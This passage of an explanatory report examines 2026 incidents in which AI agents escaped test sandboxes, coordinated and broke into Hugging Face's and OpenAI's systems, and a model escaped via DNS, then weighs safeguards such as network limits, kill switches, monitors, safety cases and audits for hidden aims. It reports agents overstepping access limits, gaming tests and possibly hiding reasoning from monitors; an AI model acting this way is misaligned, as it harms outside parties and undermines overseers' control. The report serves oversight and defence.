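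The agents' full records are a different matter. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. If the average was two million tokens, at three-quarters of a word each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need

1,300 × 2,000,000 × 0.75 ÷ 250 ÷ 60 = 130,000 hours

or about 65 working years. Those transcripts were also a selection made with hindsight, from tens of thousands of runs.

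So the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. They say the agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data, and another made up differences between two datasets. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies, but weren't confident that they would have caught them.

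### The sceptics' reply

Many security specialists think the main lesson of the July incident is that OpenAI built a bad test. In Origo's *Emberi hiba okozhatta a mesterséges intelligencia szokatlan kibertámadását* (2026), security researcher Martin Boone called the incident an apparent human error and said he would expect an isolated test to have no physical connection to the internet, while Jake Williams, another specialist, blamed a huge failure of control on OpenAI's part. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, also argues that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents, and that commentators repeated the industry's own story about how powerful the agents were.

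Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun made a related point in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*. He thinks OpenAI's warnings about danger also advertise its technology as powerful and worth investing in. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) worry in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of rogue agents draws investigators away from managers' decisions. Neither argument implies that the agents were harmless, since a company can exaggerate a danger for its own benefit and still be responsible for a real one.

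Much of the evidence supports the sceptics. OpenAI wasn't running the monitoring on these tests that it already used on other work, and it later found that the current version of that monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In an evaluation OpenAI created after the incident, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by more than a hundredfold when it ran with the scaffold and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. People could also have intervened earlier. One OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage in July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

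AISI, too, had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. Some of its prompts wrongly led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. Its staff stopped every run within about an hour of an alert.

The claim that ordinary security work contained these incidents is weaker. AISI's hour began with the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned actions had started on 25 July. At OpenAI, a large share of the agents on the board, including the leading coordinators, suddenly stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process unexpectedly ended the runs. The attack had already largely subsided by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. Other agents then spent six days working their way into OpenAI's systems before an alert exposed them.

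Bad test design doesn't explain everything either. In some of AISI's runs, the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly but still went outside it. A hundredfold reduction may also not be enough when a company runs tens of thousands of agents. A proportional cut in the number of attackers would have left seven instead of 700. Seven might never have organised themselves, but a single agent found the credentials that made it possible to get into Hugging Face.

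### A new problem or a harder old one

Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, argues that the incident was an old security problem. OpenAI separated its agents from one another but let all of them reach a shared component with network access, which he calls a classic failure of isolation. Security engineers have struggled for more than 30 years with sandboxes, the closed environments in which they run untrusted code. They now assume that someone will eventually break out, so they add further barriers and monitoring to limit the damage.

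The agents' speed doesn't obviously change this. They first broke into Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July and took about a day to spread through much of its infrastructure. A security team on call can respond within a day. OpenAI's alert came eight days later, so the delay had more to do with what the company was watching than with the agents' speed. Defenders have long relied on automatic cut-offs for attacks that take seconds.

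Self-correction makes a defence harder to maintain. A fixed piece of malicious software stops working when someone repairs the flaw it uses, whereas the agents found new routes after OpenAI had closed an old one. Suppose each attempt on a barrier has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

for n attempts, which gives 1% for one attempt, 63% for 100 and 99.9% for 700. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same way, which makes the true figure lower. But agents that learn from failed attempts and share what they learn make it higher. Human intruders also persist, adapt and cooperate, so this too is a harder version of a familiar problem.

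Others doubt that familiar methods will be enough. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Cotra told Axios that the agents kept coordinating even after they had found the answers. Stronger barriers would limit what such agents can reach without changing what they try to do. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, harshly criticizes OpenAI's technical blunders and language that treats the agents as people. Yet she too thinks that a better reward function is necessary, and perhaps an entirely new way of developing agents.

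Evidence also suggests that defences haven't kept pace. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, describes exercises the institute ran in 2025 to simulate a loss of control at a leading AI company. It concluded that existing monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do. Hugging Face detected its intruders largely with AI-based defences. OpenAI now wants safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves", which in practice means AI will do much of the monitoring.

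The sceptics' case is weakest on monitoring. Hiring more people would have solved the problem of the 70,000 messages, but no company will hire enough to read every transcript. If an AI monitor shares a fault with the agents it watches, a second copy will probably miss the same things. Security teams have always had to worry about dishonest guards, but they could usually choose guards who had little in common with the intruders. Speed and self-correction alone don't make control a new kind of problem, but they create far more work than people can check, so people have to rely on monitors whose judgement they can't fully verify.

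A company could find out how much this matters by running the same kind of agents in a properly sealed test with every ordinary safeguard switched on. People would then examine a random sample of the runs that the AI monitors had cleared. If they found almost nothing that the monitors had missed, Horatau's view would look right. If they kept finding serious cases, better isolation would still limit the damage, but it wouldn't show which agents to trust.

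## Choosing safeguards for each kind of change

Most safeguards act on only one part of a system. Cutting an agent's network connection limits what it can reach during a task, but it won't stop a training run from teaching the next version to hide errors. Reviewing that training run doesn't affect agents already in use. Choosing a safeguard therefore starts with deciding which change it has to address.

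It also helps to know how people would notice a safeguard's failure. A log will show when a blocked connection starts working, but a test will keep producing good results after a model has learned to recognise it.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

In-task self-correction changes only the context, and nobody can review every possible context in advance. A company can instead limit the tools an agent may call, the network addresses it can reach, the files and accounts it can open, and the time it has. The coding assistant only has to edit one project and run its tests, so it doesn't need the payroll password or access to the open internet.

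These limits work even if nobody knows the agent's objective. A network block applies whether the agent is trying to fetch a software package or attack a stranger's server. Time limits matter because an agent that keeps trying may eventually get through a barrier that stops most attempts. They are less effective if the agent keeps its memory between runs, because it can then build on earlier progress.

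Long tasks also reveal problems that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when staff began using it. The company paused access, wrote new tests, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

Limits usually fail through a route that nobody thought to close. In September 2026, a model in training at OpenAI got out through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains that these lookups were too weakly filtered, which let the model consult an outside chatbot.

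OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), sandboxes restrict each model's privileges, virtual machines separate the training job from the underlying computer, and further barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models keep trying to break out or to contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a good way to find gaps early, but there may still be gaps that these models miss.

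No limit of this kind prevents harm from actions that it permits. For example, an assistant that is allowed to edit a project can replace a working compiler with a lookup table. Models also need access to do useful work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that once OpenAI's employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring.

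### Checking the result and the method

An independent check keeps a bad correction out of the finished work. The checker can be a person, a different model or a set of hidden tests, provided the agent can't influence it. Chen and colleagues rank judges from formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, down to a system's assessment of its own work. A company should use the strongest judge the task allows.

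Even a perfect check of the result can miss how the agent got it. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that could already produce the right answers still attacked another company. So the checker also needs a record of the agent's actions, stored where the agent can't edit it. The check is failing if users keep finding faults in work that passed, or if scores rise on visible tests but not on hidden ones.

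### The power to stop a run

Three delays determine how long a misbehaving agent keeps going: the time to notice, the time to decide, and the time to shut it down. In the DNS incident, Diario TI reports, OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, staff were unsure whether they should stop it, and someone finally ended it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. The agent therefore had up to

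15 + 150 = 165 minutes

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out a rule for the most serious alerts. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A written rule like this is not enough if people don't know when it applies.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs that the company introduced in November. Each job gets an identity number, and the software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room before producing any output. Once someone cancels the number, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The stop doesn't depend on the researcher's own code, which may be faulty.

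A fast switch shortens only the last of the three delays. If staff hesitate for two and a half hours, the total is still about 165 minutes. It falls to about 46 minutes if they follow the 30-minute rule, and to about 16 if the monitor triggers the stop automatically. Automatic stops will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but this seems acceptable for jobs that nobody outside the company depends on.

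If Control Room breaks down, the models stop too. This is the right way for such a system to fail, because an attacker gains nothing by disabling it. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this protection applied first to research on frontier models, with the rest to follow within days, and that OpenAI keeps looking for models running outside the system. The obvious weakness is a job that never registered with Control Room. Stopping a model also doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending data to an outside server.

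The switch is useless without a monitor that detects trouble. When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A replay is a fairly easy test, because the company already knew what had happened. The September alert is better evidence, since nobody had chosen that incident in advance. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

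### What the 2026 pauses held back

AI companies paused or delayed several kinds of work in 2026, and the pauses didn't all address the same change.

| Company and time | What it held back | What this limited |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | frontier models in research clusters that could run code or use internet tools | actions of existing models |
| OpenAI, by August | reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | new weights |
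| OpenAI, from September | training and evaluation of its most capable models, for 11 days | both |
| Anthropic, reported in December | pre-training of new frontier models, for six weeks | successors |

If a company pauses only training, its existing agents keep working, and training that doesn't need tools can continue if the company pauses only its agents' use of tools. Neither pause changes any model's objective. A pause gives the company time, so its value depends on what the company does before resuming.

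After the September pause, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider. This addressed the route the agent had used but not why it looked for a way out, which would take further work on training. Anthropic's delay had a different purpose. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its decision was independent of any safety incidents. Delaying pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, slows the arrival of successors even if every existing model behaves perfectly.

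### Records, tests and approval for new weights

Each model's version record should list the fingerprint of its weights, the model it came from, the data and reward code used to train it, and any other model that wrote its training data or scored its answers. The record lets people find everything a bad update affected, though it doesn't prevent the update. If version 7 of the coding assistant wrote practice problems for version 8 and graded answers for version 9, a fault in version 7 is a reason to examine versions 8 and 9 and any model they helped train.

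OpenAI has proposed this sort of tracing. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should be able to identify every later use of a misaligned model, including data generation and scoring, so they can remove the effects of its output. Any contribution that nobody logged will be missing from the record, and the gap becomes obvious when investigators can't tell which model produced a batch of data.

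New weights also need new tests, because an update can affect tasks nobody meant to change. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies, covers testing during training, before deployment and after deployment. Tests during training matter because a model may become dangerous partway through a long run, while staff are already using early copies.

Small losses can add up if testers compare each version only with the one before. Under a rule that accepts a loss of up to one point, a system could lose 12 points over 12 monthly updates without failing a review. Comparing every version with a fixed early one prevents this. Fresh tests still miss problems they don't measure, and the first sign of one is often a user's complaint.

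Human approval of training runs ensures that a person decides whether to make each new version. It also limits compounding, because a loop can't complete more generations than people approve. But approvers typically see a summary of the data, not the millions of examples in it. If nobody has refused or delayed a run for a year, or a huge run gets the same ten-minute review as a tiny one, approval has probably become a formality.

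These safeguards depend on an evaluator that the trained system can't read or change. The system also shouldn't be able to choose which tests count or train the model that scores it. A widening gap between its scores on the protected and visible tests suggests that it has learned to satisfy the visible ones. If both scores rise but users see no improvement, the protected tests may have leaked or measure the wrong thing.

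### Protecting and comparing objectives

A written objective is the easiest kind to protect. The company can keep it in a file that the coding assistant can read but not edit, and check before each run that the file's fingerprint hasn't changed. People must still be able to edit the file, because they may discover that the original objective was badly written.

Protecting a file that states a model's intended behaviour does not protect the model's learned disposition. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company admitted its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version. If a model's behaviour changes but the file doesn't, the file has failed as a safeguard or was never enough.

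Nor can people leave the agent to guard its own goal, since the formal result that it would do so assumes a perfect optimiser.

To look for a change in disposition, testers can give successive versions the same tests for a suspected goal, such as bugs with a tempting shortcut. This can reveal a shift, but a fault that both versions share won't appear in the comparison. The method also needs many trials to rule out rare behaviour. If a tester sees no failure in n independent trials, then with 95% confidence

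true failure rate ≤ about 3 / n

With 3,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, so an assistant that handles 10,000 tasks a day could fail ten times a day. The formula also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real work. A model that recognises a test may behave differently, and then even a million clean trials would be weak evidence of its real behaviour. Bad behaviour that turns up in real work but never in tests is a clear sign of this.

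### Audits for hidden aims

Unlike a comparison, which needs a suspected goal, an audit for hidden aims starts without one. Auditors search the training data for accidental rewards, put the model in unusual situations, read its written reasoning, and examine its internal activity for patterns that its answers don't reveal.

The written reasoning is useful only if training doesn't teach the model to censor it. If a grader penalises every mention of cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI therefore recommends hiding this reasoning from automated graders. Monitors can still read it, provided their findings don't become another training reward.

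One way to find out how good the auditors are is to train a copy of the model with a known aim and see whether they find it without being told. The results put a number on how reassuring a clean audit is. Say the auditors begin with a 10% suspicion that a model has a hidden aim, find such aims 80% of the time, and raise a false alarm over 5% of innocent models. After a clean audit, the remaining probability is

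(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 2.3%

If auditors find only 40% of hidden aims, the chance that one remains after a clean audit is 6.6%, so the audit has barely helped. These figures are invented, and an aim that arises naturally in training may be harder to find than one researchers planted. A clean audit is therefore a poor reason to remove the other safeguards, even though it is a good reason to be more confident.

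### Company thresholds for AI research

Leading AI companies have policies that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect is comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

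At the High level, OpenAI mainly needs better security, such as protection against theft of the model's weights. At the Critical level, it must have sufficient safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model, and must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

Anthropic's test is whether AI research is making about two years of progress in a single year. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has one threshold for AI progress accelerating well beyond its historical rate, and another for a model that can automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost.

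Under these tests, a company could be close to Anthropic's threshold while remaining far from OpenAI's. OpenAI's example of a fivefold speed-up is a model generation that takes four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024. At 1.9 times the old pace, METR's central estimate for Anthropic, those 20 weeks would become about ten and a half. The comparison is rough because the baselines differ.

The fivefold test also gives late warning. At five times the 2024 rate, a company would make 15 months of progress in three months and still might not have met the condition of "several months". The superhuman scientist is supposed to provide earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, which calls for independent evaluation, objects that the framework contains no criterion for recognising one.

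The essay also points out that, in the safety document for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. METR's later assessment of Anthropic shows that outsiders can do this work, though the redactions limit what others can learn from it. OpenAI may fix some of these problems, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

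In December, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. InfoCom reports that a company would have to prove its safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass a set level. OpenAI prefers to base the levels on perplexity, combined with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8.

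Perplexity measures a model's weights, so it can't detect what a better scaffold adds. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity also misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. Two models that predict text equally well may also pursue different objectives. The proposal partly allows for this by requiring the company, at the first level, to show that people can still monitor the model.

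The Institute for Security and Technology notes in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* that there is no consensus on what should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute expects self-improvement to build up through tools and coordination between agents, as well as better models. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson therefore considers which configurations need stronger safeguards. Judging configurations is better than judging the model alone, since the Darwin Gödel Machine made large gains without any new model weights.

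The thresholds for AI research are useful for deciding when development has become too fast or too automated for existing oversight, but none of them measures whether a model's objective has changed.

### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the practice to safety-critical industries. A safety case is usually made before a system enters use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation earlier, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

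Unlike the thresholds, this proposal covers all three kinds of change:

- For actions during training, developers strengthen the sandboxes, attack them with copies of the model from the same run, and keep records that nobody can alter.
- For new weights, they review the training data and repair tasks that reward cheating.
- For the objective, they penalise attempts to exploit the training tasks, and track whether the model recognises that it is being tested. If this happens too often, the run can't proceed.

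*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the Wallstreetcn journalist 卜, describes the approval process for training runs. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and estimates the risk separately in a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. A run pauses automatically if staff don't acknowledge a priority alert in time. There must also be a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the case.

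The dissenting report is probably the most valuable part, because a team that wants its run approved has little reason to look hard for objections. The individual vetoes help too, since one worried leader doesn't have to persuade the others. But all of these people work for a company that gains from finishing the run. OpenAI would give its internal oversight bodies and auditors access to the evidence, which helps but doesn't give an independent body the power to refuse a run. The company calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

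The Indian Express notes that the guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They therefore left out evaluations like the one the July agents were taking part in. By November, according to Raj, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

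Approving every update to a learning system would overwhelm a regulator, but a single approval would soon be out of date. European and American rules both address this by letting the developer describe the permitted changes beforehand.

Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the rules or alters its intended purpose. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system, such as one that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, needs a new assessment. If such a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider defined and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. The provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs return as inputs and reinforce the bias.

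The rule applies to the whole system, so an edit to the scaffold can count as a change even if the weights stay the same. An ordinary correction within a task doesn't modify the system. A change of objective is harder to classify, because "intended purpose" means the use the provider specifies, not the disposition a model has learned. If the coding assistant starts to favour passing tests over producing working software, its intended purpose is still to repair software. The change would count under this rule only if it affected compliance in some other way.

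The Act largely exempts research and development before a system reaches the market or enters use, and companies train successor systems during this stage. It sets separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with these duties and California's law in mind. The framework covers models the company has released, and it also covers internal models in some cases, when the risk is that they might get around oversight.

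The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks, including their combined effect. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan will generally need one.

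For example, the plan for software that looks for fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided the new version finds at least 92% of the fractures in a protected test set and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy bones. A version that finds 91% would not be released. A version that also looks for tumours would fall outside the plan, however accurate it is, because it has a new use.

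A company could write a similar plan for the coding assistant. It might allow monthly retraining on new programming languages and require hidden tests, a comparison with the original version, and a check for shortcuts on tasks where the assistant could pass the tests without repairing the software. It would exclude new permissions, changes to the evaluator, and any training data the assistant had chosen. If an update failed a test, the company would keep the old version.

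A plan that sets limits on updates in advance suits weight-level changes well because it fixes the standard before anyone sees the result. It works less well for frontier models. The makers of a fracture detector can list most of the ways it could get worse because it does only one task, but a larger general model may gain an ability that nobody expected, and the plan would have no limit for it. Such plans are safest for small, frequent updates, with a full review of each new generation.

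### An approved model with an open network

A company can apply a strict safeguard to the wrong change. A hypothetical laboratory records every version of its weights, tests each one thoroughly and requires three people to approve any training run. Version 12 of its coding assistant passes its tests in March. In 3,000 trials in a sealed environment, it never tries to get around a restriction.

In May, an engineer gets tired of approving software downloads by hand and gives the assistant open network access. The laboratory's rules don't require a review, because the weights haven't changed, nobody has planned a training run, and the fingerprint matches the one in the record.

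The 3,000 clean trials are still consistent with a failure rate of 0.1%. At 10,000 tasks a day, this allows ten attempts a day to get around a restriction. In the sealed environment, such an attempt would have ended in an error message. With an open network, some will reach other people's computers. If one attempt in 20 succeeds, the result is

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5 intrusions a day

or one every two days. This is a pessimistic case, since the true rate could be much lower or even zero. But nothing in the approval process would distinguish the pessimistic case from the harmless one, because the process looks only at changes to the weights.

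More training could reduce the rate at which the assistant makes such attempts. But even if it halved the rate, an intrusion would still occur every four days, and the new version would need weeks of testing. Restricting the assistant to a short list of download servers can take effect the same afternoon. If that blocks 99% of the successful routes, the expected time between intrusions grows from two days to 200.

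The laboratory should also change what triggers a review. New tools, wider permissions, a different scaffold or many more copies can make an approved model dangerous, so each needs approval, even if it takes only a few minutes. The assistant's March approval could then still cover the work it did in March, without extending to a setting that nobody tested.

Arguments about capability thresholds can lead to the same mistake. After the July incident, Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether the model had crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if it hadn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. That was reasonable, but even a model clearly below Critical shouldn't have been able to reach another company's servers.

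A laboratory makes the opposite mistake if it is perfectly sealed but trains each version on whatever transcripts passed the tests, without examining them. No agent escapes and no intrusion alarm goes off, but each version hides errors more often than the last, and every customer gets that behavior on the day of release.

### Safeguards against the three kinds of change

"Little" in the table means that the safeguard may still be worth having, but shouldn't count as protection against that change.

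| Safeguard | In-task self-correction | Weights and successors | Objective | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on tools, network, permissions and time | strong, if no route stays open | block access to training code and data | limit the harm but leave the objective alone | forbidden connections or file changes in the logs |
| Independent check of results and actions | keeps bad work out | keeps bad examples out of training data | can reveal suspicious methods | users find faults in work that passed |
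| Power to halt | stops further actions but can't undo earlier ones | can end a training run | little, unless someone notices the change | long delays between alert and stop |
| Version records | little | trace which models a bad one affected | help to date a shift | nobody can identify the source of data or output |
| Fresh evaluation after each change | little | finds losses that the tests cover | helps only if the tests separate the possible goals | problems in use that no test measured |
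| Human approval of training runs | little | prevents updates that nobody chose | depends on what the approvers can see | nobody ever refuses or delays a run |
| Evaluator out of the system's reach | stops an agent from editing its own tests | makes gains more credible | keeps the standard from changing unnoticed | protected and visible scores move apart |
| Goal file the system can't edit | keeps the instruction intact | little | protects the written objective only | behaviour changes while the file stays the same |
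| Comparison of behaviour across versions | little | finds unintended side effects | detects shifts, but not faults that both versions share | bad behaviour in real work that never appears in tests |
| Audit for hidden aims | little | can delay a release | reduces doubt without removing it | auditors miss aims that researchers planted |
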